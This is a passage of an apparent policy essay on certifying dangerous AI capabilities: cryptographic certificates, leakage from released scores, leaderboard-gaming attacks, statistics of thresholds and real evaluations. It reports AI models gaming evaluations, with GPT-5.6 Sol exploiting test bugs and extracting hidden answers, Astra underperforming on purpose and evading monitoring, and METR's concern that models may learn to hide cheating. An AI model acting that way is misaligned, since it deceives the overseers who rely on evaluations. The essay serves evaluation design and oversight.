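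With this division, a bribed auditor could not change a 46 to a 36, and would never need a copy of the weights. A bribed or careless auditor could still approve an easy test or overlook a password. But the commitments fix the tasks, the prompts and the weights, so a regulator that doubts the first auditor can send a second one to examine the same evidence.

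## What a released result gives away

Zero-knowledge proofs, functional encryption and secure enclaves hide everything except the output the parties agreed to release. Their guarantees do not cover what people can infer from that output. Recipients can learn little from a single score, such as 36 out of 200. But evaluators use the same tasks many times, and recipients can learn more by comparing results.

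### Combining several answers

Suppose a regulator may ask only whether the total is below some level, but may choose a new level each time. It asks about 100, 50, 25, 37, 31, 34, 35 and 36, and learns that the total is below 100, 50 and 37 but not below any of the others. The total must be 36. There are 201 possible totals at the start, and each question roughly halves the number remaining. Eight questions are always enough, because $2^8 = 256$, which is more than 201.

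This can also happen without anybody planning it. If four governments with alarm levels of 30, 35, 40 and 50 each get a threshold certificate, they can compare the four and learn that the total lies between 35 and 39.

Two exact totals can reveal the result of a single task, as two functional keys can. An evaluator could accidentally reveal a task's result if it published a model's total, discovered that the task had leaked, and then published a corrected total without that task. A rule against publishing totals for small groups of tasks would not prevent this, since both totals cover large groups.

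Anyone who has enough different totals can reconstruct the whole list, as with functional keys. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) cites a 2003 theorem by Dinur and Nissim showing that this holds for confidential databases in general, up to a very small error.

Small random changes to the answers are a weak defence. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) considers a system that adds −1, 0 or 1 at random to every answer. If the true total is 36, someone who asks for it ten times has about a 97% chance of seeing both 35 and 37, which rules out every total except 36. The evaluator could give the same answer whenever someone repeats a question, but people can ask for the total in other ways, such as by requesting the subtotals for chemistry, biology and computer intrusion and adding them up.

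### Learning about a test from its scores

A developer who submits one model after another and sees each score can learn about the hidden tasks without reading any of them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning contests like those Kaggle hosts. Participants submit a list of yes-or-no answers and see how many are correct. The attacker submits many random lists, discards those that score below half, and answers each question by a majority vote of the rest. The remaining lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote amplifies this advantage.

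Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public ranking. An attacker's final submission scored well above half on the 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000. With $k$ submissions and $n$ scored answers, the false gain in score grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$, so small tests are the most vulnerable.

If the tasks are secret, the developer cannot submit a list of answers to them, but a variant of the attack in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) would still work. The developer submits "prompt routers", programs that use a random rule to decide which of two models answers each question, and chooses the rules before seeing any of the questions.

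Suppose a developer has two models that each solve 42 tasks in the 200-task test, 22 of them the same ones, and each model always gets the same result on a given task. The models differ on 40 tasks, and a router that assigns each task to one of them at random also solves about 42. The developer submits 50 such routers, keeps those that scored below 42, and builds a final router that follows their majority vote on each task. It would solve about 32 of the hidden tasks, well below the alarm level of 40. With 200 submissions, it would solve about 26, while the lowest-scoring random router would solve about 33. On new tasks, the final router would still solve about 21%, like the two models it uses.

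An auditor who inspected the submission would notice such a crude router. A developer could achieve a similar effect more slowly through ordinary development, by keeping every change that lowered the score and undoing every change that raised it.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on a competition with abstract reasoning puzzles, estimates that participants received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that participants can infer features of hidden tasks from how the score changes when they modify a submission. It calls this a substantial risk but does not measure how much participants learned.

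Other evidence is more reassuring. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested models on new versions of two image tests that the field had used for almost a decade. Scores fell on the new images, but they fell least for the later models, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the old tests. The paper concludes that the new images were slightly harder. Allouah and Duchi also cite an analysis of over 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting, meaning adaptation to one test that does not carry over to new data.

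As a possible explanation, Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who pay attention only to submissions that clearly beat their previous best ignore most of the small chance differences an attacker would exploit. This may hold for researchers who want a better image classifier, but it is less convincing for a company that must score below 40 to sell its product, especially on a test with only 200 tasks.

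### How much to tell the developer

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, turns this habit into a rule. It releases a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. Its worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than the square root. When Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions, the ranking hardly changed, so the rule did little harm to honest participants.

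One version of the Ladder sets the margin from the data. If two models get different results on 20 of the 200 tasks, the margin is about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5 tasks. A developer trying to lower its score from 42 would then not learn that a new version had scored 38.

The Ladder would be dangerous as the only report to a regulator, because it reports the best result so far, here the fewest tasks solved. If one version of a model solved 36 tasks and the next solved 60, it would still report 36. The regulator needs the actual total for every version, and only the developer's feedback should go through the Ladder. The enclave procedure by Trask and colleagues lets the parties choose who receives a result, so the regulator and the developer could get different reports.

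Developers could also get around the limits by pooling their feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that, under the Ladder, the test size needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. Companies in the same group should therefore count as one developer.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose another method, the reusable holdout. A holdout is data that an analyst sets aside to check a model. To show the danger of reusing an ordinary holdout, they generated 20,000 records with random labels, so no model could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. They used half the records for training and half as the holdout. They then built a model from 500 attributes that seemed to predict the labels in both halves, and it scored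 over 63% on the holdout.

Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout score with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false gain.

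An evaluator could use Thresholdout if the developer had practice tasks similar to the hidden ones. But 200 tasks are too few for the formal guarantee. Even to keep the error below ten percentage points with 95% probability, the proof by Dwork and colleagues requires about 480 tasks, and more if the budget is large.

The analysis of yes-or-no answers is more useful for a small test. Suppose the evaluator says only "pass" or "fail" and stops after the first pass. The developer reaches its 20th attempt only after 19 failures, so it could have written down all 20 submissions in advance. Suppose also that the 200 tasks are a random sample of a larger collection, and that each submitted model would solve 30% of that collection. Each model then has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of passing by scoring below 40, so the chance that any of the 20 passes is below 2%. The rule offers little protection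 near the alarm level, where a model can easily pass by luck.

Subtotals give a developer more information to exploit than an overall score does. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten categories each. In one version, the attacker saw a router's category scores only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it in every category. In the other, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. The final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials with category scores, compared with 49% with only overall records.

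Those attacks used at least 2,048 submissions, far more than an evaluator of hazardous abilities would allow. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. They also prove that, with enough categories, even naming only the winner can leak as much in the worst case. Giving the subtotals for chemistry, biology and intrusion to the regulator but not the developer would be sensible.

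The safest approach is to use fresh tasks for the result that counts. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers now use 120 tasks for interim scores and another 120 for final ones. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, keeps 672 questions in reserve to replace its hidden test set if that leaks. Fresh tasks can also expose adaptation to the old ones. If a model solves 30 of the old 200 tasks and 45 of 200 new ones of equal difficulty, the old score probably no longer measures its ability. However, someone has to keep writing hazardous tasks, and experts have to check every new set.

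### Adding noise to the count

Differential privacy puts a number on how much a release can reveal about one record. Let $z$ and $z'$ be two result lists that differ on a single task, and let $M$ be the random procedure that produces the published answer. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(z) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(z') \in S].$$

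A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. For a count, the usual method adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. One task changes the count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of $1/\varepsilon$. It exceeds a distance $t$ in either direction with probability $e^{-\varepsilon t}$. For the count of 36, this gives:

| | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
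|---|---|---|
| Scale of the noise | 1 task | 10 tasks |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 tasks | 14.1 tasks |
| Range that contains the published count 95% of the time | 33 to 39 | 6 to 66 |
| Chance that the published count is 40 or more | 0.9% | 34% |
| Highest confidence an attacker can reach about task 17, starting from 50% | 73% | 52% |

The last row holds even if the attacker knows the results of all the other tasks. An error of 30 people hardly matters in a database of a million patients, but in a test with 200 tasks, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 makes the published count nearly useless. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 keeps the count useful and still leaves real doubt about any one task.

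The guarantee weakens with each release because the privacy parameters add up. Ten releases at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ together give the same guarantee as one release at $\varepsilon = 1$. An evaluator that plans to publish ten counts therefore has to accept the large errors in the right-hand column for each count.

Differential privacy does not hide the overall level of capability, nor should it, since the recipient needs to know that. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the recipient can still tell a model that solves 36 tasks from one that solves 120. Differential privacy also protects groups of related tasks poorly. If 20 tasks all depend on the same step in making a nerve agent, a model that masters that step may solve 20 more tasks, and the bound for such a change is $e^{20\varepsilon}$ instead of the $e^{\varepsilon}$ that applies to a single task.

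A short answer is not automatically private in this sense, as Dwork and colleagues point out. Someone who knows that the model solved 39 of the other 199 tasks can tell from an exact "below 40" that it failed task 17. The evaluator could limit this leak by adding noise to the total before comparing it with 40. As the table shows, a model with a score of 36 would then be wrongly reported as 40 or above 0.9% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 34% of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

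The developer must not control the noise. With a true score of 46 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 27% of draws would bring the published count below 40, so a developer that could redraw the noise would soon get the result it wanted. An enclave could draw the noise once and attest that it did so. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the US Census Bureau and large technology companies already use differential privacy. In 2025, NIST published guidelines to help organisations judge vendors' claims about it.

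### Simpler limits

Evaluators can also restrict what they release without adding noise. If the threshold is fixed at 40 for everyone, nobody can find the exact total by trying different thresholds. A limit on how many questions recipients can ask works only if it covers all recipients together, since they can share their answers.

Publishing a range such as "30 to 39" hides small changes unless they cross a boundary, as a move from 39 to 40 would. Delaying results makes it harder for developers to learn from their scores. If the evaluator reports twice a year, each result covers many changes to the model, so the developer can't easily tell which one lowered the score. But delay doesn't work when a regulator must decide next week whether to allow a model's release.

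Before the test, the parties should fix the rules for when the evaluator will refuse a question, because a refusal can itself reveal information about the results. For example, if the evaluator withholds a category's subtotal whenever the model has solved every task in it, anyone who knows the rule can infer from the missing subtotal that the model solved them all. The decision to answer should depend only on the current question and earlier ones, never on the result.

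### A certificate of danger as a guide for thieves

Even a single bit can be harmful if it reveals that a particular model is dangerous. Suppose a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service has the resources to attack only one of ten companies. It believes one of them has a model above the alarm level but doesn't know which. A public certificate would raise its chance of choosing the right target from 10% to 100%. A stolen copy of the model would also be more dangerous than the public service, because the thief could remove the safeguards.

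This argument is strongest for models that the public has never used. Once a model is on sale, thieves can try it themselves, and companies advertise its skill in programming and science. If that has already made a thief 80% sure which model to steal, the certificate adds little. The certificate also helps defenders, since a regulator that knows about the danger can require better security.

The simplest remedy is to tell the regulator at once and the public only after the company has secured the weights. A zero-knowledge proof also allows a less revealing public statement:

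$$\text{the total is below 40} \quad \text{or} \quad \text{an approved auditor has certified the security of the weights.}$$

The proof would show that at least one half is true without revealing which. The public would learn that the company had met its obligations, and a thief could not tell from the certificate whether the model was dangerous. This works only if companies with harmless models also use the "or" version, and if strict security is common enough that guards and locked server rooms do not reveal which models are dangerous.

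### What a refusal signals

Publishing nothing may not protect a company, because recipients can draw conclusions from its silence. Suppose five developers know their scores, which are 10, 20, 30, 50 and 60, where lower is better, and can prove them at no cost. If none of them published, recipients would assume the average of 34 for each. The developers with 10, 20 and 30 would therefore gain by publishing. The average for the remaining two would then be 55, so the developer with 50 would publish too. Recipients could then infer that the last developer had the worst score. Economists call this *unravelling*.

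With threshold certificates, disclosure stops at the alarm level. The three developers that scored below 40 publish their certificates, and recipients conclude that the other two failed. Recipients can't tell whether a failing model scored 50 or 60, but a thief looking for dangerous models now knows which two to target. Keeping failed results secret therefore gives little protection when everyone else publishes a pass.

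In practice, a developer's silence is weaker evidence that it failed, because a small company may be unable to afford the test or may fear that its model's weights will leak. Suppose 16 of 20 developers would pass and 4 would fail. If all 16 published, every silent developer would be one that failed. If 6 of the 16 stayed silent because of the cost or the risk of leaks, only 4 of the 10 silent developers would have failed.

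Recipients may also not know whether a silent developer has a result at all, so a developer that failed can claim it never took the test. A public log of every started run, as in the enclave scheme by Schnabl and colleagues, would rule out that excuse. METR's pilot let companies drop out unnoticed, so the excuse remained available. A log strengthens unravelling, which helps a regulator but hurts a company with an honest reason to withdraw.

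Recipients also have to agree on which certificate to expect. If there are 50 tests, a developer can publish only the three it passed, and nobody will notice that any particular one is missing. Selective publication is even easier where companies can withdraw results, as they could on Chatbot Arena according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. A developer might also publish a result that a regulator would consider a failure, because not all customers regard a high score as bad. An army looking for a model that can break into computers, for example, may take "above 40" as a recommendation.

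A government could require every developer to take the same test and report the result confidentially, then publish only a summary, such as "4 of 20 models reached the alarm level". This would avoid both publishing a list of targets and misleading people by staying silent. The public would learn how common dangerous models are but not who owns them, and would have to trust the government to act on the confidential results.

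## Pass-or-fail certificates for graded capability evidence

The model in the 200-task test would get its threshold certificate with a score of 36. But a second run, a larger computing budget or a different rule about cheating could change the result, and the certificate doesn't show how close the score was to the threshold. Developers of leading models also weigh many kinds of evidence when deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level, often without a fixed numerical cutoff.

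### The case for a single threshold

A rival who sees only a threshold certificate cannot tell a weak model from one just under the alarm level. Once a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave covers the count, comparing the count with the threshold of 40 adds almost no computation, although comparisons are hard for functional encryption.

A yes-or-no answer also suits rules that set a threshold. If a licence or treaty requires action at 40 solved tasks, officials do not have to debate what a score of 36 means. The parties settle the threshold before they know whom the result will favour.

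This works well for a model that solves 5 tasks or 150, but difficulties arise when a model scores near the pass-or-fail threshold, where the developer has the most at stake.

### How much a score of 36 proves

"36 is below 40" is a true statement about one run on 200 tasks. A regulator usually wants to know something broader, namely how often the model would solve hazardous tasks of this kind. Suppose the 200 tasks are a random sample from a large collection, and the model would solve a share $p$ of that collection. The probability that it solves $c$ or fewer of the 200 is then

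$$\Pr[X \le c] = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{200}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{200-k}.$$

A model with a true rate of 22%, which is above the alarm level, would still get the certificate with probability 0.223 (the sum up to $c = 39$). A model at exactly 20% would score 36 or lower 27% of the time, so a score of 36 is weak evidence that the true rate is below 20%.

The same formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 24% for the true rate. This range includes the alarm level of 20%. A score of 36 or more has a probability of 2.5% if the true rate is at the lower end, as does a score of 36 or less if it is at the upper end.

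The parties could demand stronger evidence by setting the limit at the highest count $c$ for which a model with a true rate of 20% would score $c$ or less at most 5% of the time. That probability is 4.3% for $c = 30$ and 6.3% for $c = 31$, so the limit is 30. A score of 30 or less supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 20%, but the score of 36 does not.

| True rate | Chance of scoring below 40 | Chance of scoring 30 or less |
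|---|---|---|
| 15% | 97% | 55% |
| 18% | 74% | 16% |
| 20% | 47% | 4.3% |
| 22% | 22% | under 1% |
| 25% | 4% | under 0.1% |

The stricter rule is hard on developers whose models really are below the line. A model with a true rate of 18% would pass only 16% of the time. More tasks would help, but a great many more. For that model to have an 80% chance of passing, the usual approximation gives a test size of

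$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80} + 0.842\sqrt{0.18 \times 0.82}}{0.20 - 0.18}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}400,$$

and experts would have to write and check every task.

The parties also have to decide who bears the risk when a score is inconclusive. Showing at the same confidence that the true rate is *above* 20% would take a score of 50 or more, so scores from 31 to 49, including 36, support neither claim. A rule that flags a model only at 40 or above leaves the public with the risk of a false pass, while one that clears a model only at 30 or below leaves the developer with the risk of a false alarm.

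These figures understate the uncertainty if the tasks are related. Suppose the 200 tasks come in 40 groups of five, each group built around one laboratory technique, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance then grows by a factor of $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$, and the interval around 18% widens to roughly 9% to 27%.

A regulator may instead care only about these 200 tasks, for example because they cover every step of a known route to a weapon. Then the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5, five runs averaging 36 are enough, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is $36 + 1.645 \times 5/\sqrt{5} = 39.7$. Running the evaluation five times takes far less work than writing 2,200 new tasks.

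### Proving the statistical claim

The confidence calculation needs no new cryptography. For the stricter certificate, the prover only has to replace "below 40" with "30 or less" in the statement, and anyone can check the calculation behind the 30 in a spreadsheet.

A developer can also prove that an announced interval matches its hidden count. The evaluator publishes a table with 201 rows, one for each possible count, giving the lower and upper ends of the interval for that count. The developer then proves that the announced ends come from the row for its count. An exact interval would reveal the count, because every row is different. If the table rounds the ends outwards to multiples of five percentage points, a count of 36 gives "10% to 25%", as does every other count from 30 to 37.

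The interval still assumes that the 200 tasks are a random sample. The evaluator can make part of that assumption provable by writing 2,000 tasks, publishing a commitment to all of them, and then selecting the 200 using a random number that both sides help generate. The result then extends to the 2,000 with a known margin of error. However, experts would have to write ten times as many tasks and would still have to judge whether they represent the danger.

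### Attempts, budgets and cheating

Results from real tests also depend on choices that a single yes or no hides. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network to test whether models can carry out an entire cyberattack. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10.

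Both versions meet a threshold of one success, but only the later version meets a threshold of success in more than half of attempts. An evaluator who tried the earlier version once would probably have seen it fail.

Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from 7% to 65% for the earlier version and from 26% to 88% for the later one. Fisher's exact test gives about a 37% chance of a difference of three or more successes even if the two versions were equally capable. AISI's second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, is better evidence of improvement. The later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it.

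A certificate that shows only whether a model finished the attack would also hide partial progress. The earlier version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Opus 4.6 would get the same result as a model that could not complete the first step. AISI also cautions that its networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so finishing the attack does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

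The computing budget can change the answer even more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI estimates that the best models have an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per hacking task, and 14 hours with 50 million. If a law set the threshold at 8 hours, a developer could truthfully certify that such a model was below it by using the smaller budget. No model that AISI tested completed the 32-step attack with less than 30 million tokens.

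AISI therefore describes capability as a curve over budgets. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound, so it cannot show that the model stays below 40.

It is less clear how far such curves keep rising. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which studied AISI's two simulations, found no plateau within the budgets it tried. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, which also published Cankaya's proposal, finds that performance does level off past some number of tokens, but that this number is higher for newer models. AISI found that every model levelled off on a medical benchmark, and suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, as in programming. An evaluator can test for a plateau by raising the budget. If a model solves 36 tasks at both 5,000 and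 50,000 tokens per task, a certificate of "below 40" is much more convincing.

The treatment of cheating can also decide the result. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

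| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

With an alarm level of 50 hours, the model would pass under the first treatment and fail under the other two. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research and development.

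Suppose the grading program in the 200-task test had counted 44 solutions, 8 of which were tricks that fooled it. The score would be 44 with the tricks included and 36 without them. Excluding them seems fair for chemistry, where the ability to fool a grading program adds no danger. It is less clearly fair for computer intrusion, where the tasks test the ability to find unintended ways in. A proof can cover either rule, but someone still has to choose the rule and detect the tricks.

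A threshold can also mislead if, as METR argues about misbehaviour, a lower number is not always better news. METR found the visible cheating partly reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could catch bad behaviour, and warned that much less of it in future models might mean that they had learned to hide it. An honest model and one that hides its misbehaviour well could both receive a certificate of "fewer than 10 incidents".

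### How developers decide that a model has reached a level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify a number of systems or a success rate.

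On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. This corresponds to treating a result in the undecided zone of the 200-task test as an alarm.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September and firmly concluded that Astra had reached the level. The model had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a protected operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on all of this evidence together.

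OpenAI could in principle prove some of these findings without revealing the exploits. For example, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a secret file makes a particular version of a browser run a command it should block. This claim, like Google's, is that something can be done. But no proof could show that two or three such systems count as "many", or that the experts gave no help that mattered.

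Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. In its *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

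Anthropic seems to treat doubt differently for CB-1 and CB-2. For Claude Opus 5 in July, it wrote that it would "treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities, wording that allows for precaution without proof. For CB-2, it treated the uncertain case as falling below the threshold. This may be reasonable, since the safeguards for CB-2 would presumably be more burdensome, but a recipient could not tell from a certificate stating only "CB-2 not reached" which way the company had resolved its doubts.

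The newest case is similar. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company again found CB-2 not reached, and he asks what number would trigger it. The question is fair, because the company can keep raising a threshold if it never specifies what result would cross it. He also reports METR's estimate that the model speeds up research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. If a rule set its limit at a factor of 2, the central estimate would fall just below it and the upper estimate well above it.

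The wording of a threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic revised CB-2 in 2026 and called the change a clarification. The earlier description concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the later one requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists. A certificate of "CB-2 not reached" should include a hash of the exact definition so recipients can tell which version it refers to.

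Anthropic's revised policy puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third party's notes on the company's April 2026 system card. One reason for relying on judgement, according to the notes, is that the newest models reach the top of many tests. Once a model solves nearly everything in a test, its score cannot show how far beyond the threshold the model is.

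### What else a certificate could contain

Several fixed thresholds reveal more than one does. With thresholds at 20, 30, 40 and 50, the developer would prove, for example, that its score was at least 30 and below 40, which is the same as publishing a band. Each band can have its own consequences, such as better security from 30 and a pause at 40.

AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark that Google's enclave pilot used, publishes bands. It measures how often a chatbot gives answers that violate its standard. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* compares that number with a reference built from the two best-performing small open models:

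| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | fewer than 0.1% of all answers |
| Very Good | less than half as many as the reference |
| Good | between half and 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | more than 1.5 times as many |
| Poor | more than 3 times as many |

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that the grades are meant for non-experts, while specialists can look at results for each of the 12 kinds of hazard. Grades lose a good deal of detail. If the reference gave violating answers to 2% of prompts, models at 1.1% and 2.9% would both be "Good", while one at 3.1% would be "Fair". MLCommons also warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, grading errors and variation in the chatbots' replies, any of which could easily change the grade of a model near a boundary.

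Relative grades also don't measure absolute danger. "Good" means about as safe as the reference model, so the grades could stay the same if every model became twice as dangerous. That is acceptable for someone choosing a chatbot, but a regulator worried about nerve agents needs a fixed scale, or at least a reference model that never changes and whose result the evaluator has committed to.

An interval shows the uncertainty that a band leaves out. A score of 36 reported as "30 to 39" looks safely below the alarm threshold, but the rounded interval "10% to 25%" shows that the true rate may be above it. Both reveal about the same amount about the count, so the interval seems better for a recipient who can interpret it.

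A curve of tasks solved against token budget is more informative still. Suppose the model solves 24 tasks with 1,000 tokens per task, 36 with 5,000 and 48 with 25,000. Each fivefold increase adds 12 tasks, so the model would reach the alarm level at about 8,500 tokens per task. The evaluator needs only one run at the highest budget if the model did not pace itself to use the whole budget, because the log records how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task.

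Curves are harder to prove than single scores. At Attestable's apparent speed of 53 tokens per second, a zero-knowledge proof of one attempt with AISI's budget of 100 million tokens would take about three weeks, even if the system could handle texts of that length. An enclave would be more practical. Criminals could also use the full curve to work out how much computing they need to buy, so the public could get only the band at each budget while the regulator gets the counts.

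Finally, the certificate can be a verdict with signed reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes this form. For example, it argues that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely" and supports this with four narrower claims, two of which conclude only that it is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". The four claims can add up to a strong argument if they are independent, but they may share a weakness, which readers can look for if they see the claims separately.

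For the 200-task test, an auditor might sign this statement: "The model solved 36 tasks with 5,000 tokens each. Its true success rate is probably between 13% and 24%. I judge the model to be below the alarm level because the tasks it solved do not combine into a working procedure. I would change my mind if it solved 40 tasks with 25,000 tokens each." A proof or an enclave can back the first sentence, and anyone can check the second, assuming the tasks were sampled at random. The third is the auditor's judgment. The fourth is the most useful safeguard against later changes to the threshold, because a second auditor can run the test it describes.

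| Released statement | What it reveals about the score of 36 | What can back it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | It is between 0 and 39 | Proof or enclave |
| Undecided at 95% confidence | It is between 31 and 49 | Proof or enclave |
| In the band 30 to 39 | It is between 30 and 39 | Proof or enclave |
| Rounded interval of 10% to 25% | It is between 30 and 37 | Proof or enclave, if the sampling was random |
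| 24, 36 and 48 at three budgets | Everything, and how it changes with computing | Mainly an enclave |
| Verdict with reasons | Whatever the reasons mention | Proof or enclave for the numbers, a signature for the judgement |

The statement should include the test conditions, whatever its format. AISI gives a good example when it says that in its set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. A shorter statement that omits these conditions, such as "Claude Sonnet 4.5 is below one hour", would be much easier to misuse.

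### Landing just under the line

Developers who know the threshold can aim to score just below it. A company whose model would solve 43 tasks might remove material on nerve agents from the training data until the score fell to 39. If this makes the model less dangerous, the rule has worked. But the company might instead remove only the abilities that the test covers, or keep the score just below the threshold and add the missing ability in an update. AISI notes that later versions of the same model can be considerably more capable, as happened with Mythos Preview. A developer could also have a model deliberately underperform on the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring.

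Thresholds for training, such as the $10^{26}$ operations in the Illinois act, have the same problem. MIRI estimates that compensating for a 10-fold cut in training computation takes about 25 times more computation when the model is used. A developer could therefore train below the threshold and make up some of the difference during use. MIRI finds that this does not entirely defeat such thresholds, because models with more training still score higher for any given amount of computation during use.

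If many developers tune their models this way, scores will cluster at 37, 38 and 39, with few at 40 and 41. A regulator who sees the scores can spot this pattern, but threshold certificates hide it because each contains only "below 40". The regulator should receive the exact scores even if the public gets only the pass-or-fail result.

The evaluator could also keep the threshold secret. It might draw a number from 31 to 40 at random, publish a commitment to it, and reveal it after the test. A model that scored 39 would pass only if the number was 40, a one in ten chance. A model that scored 36 would pass four times in ten, and one that scored 30 would always pass. Developers would therefore have good reason to aim well below 40. However, two companies with identical models could get different results, which courts and governments may find hard to accept for a rule with serious consequences.

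Gradual consequences seem fairer. If security requirements tighten at 20, 30 and 40 solved tasks, moving from 41 to 39 loosens the requirements less than it would under an all-or-nothing rule. The margin in the statistical test also helps, because a developer that wants a good chance of scoring 30 or less has to bring the model's true solve rate down to about 15%, which is well below the alarm level.

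A margin below a capability limit is unlikely to last long while models improve quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. With a 4.7-month doubling time, models 10% below a limit would reach it in about three weeks.

### A precedent from nuclear arms control

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors have to confirm that each object is a real warhead. According to *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014), they need high confidence of this while learning nothing else about the object.

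The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from the object, keeps the data inside, and shows only a green or red light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes each side's worry about this. The country that owns the warhead fears that the device will leak secrets. The inspectors fear that the country has tampered with the device, since it usually stays in that country between inspections. Enclaves raise the same two worries.

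The light can show the result of two kinds of test. In the *attribute* method, the device checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency took this approach from 1996 to 2002. It has the same weakness as threshold certificates: an owner who knows the limits knows exactly how to cheat without detection. With a limit of 2 kilograms, for example, the owner could remove almost half of a 4-kilogram core and still get a green light.

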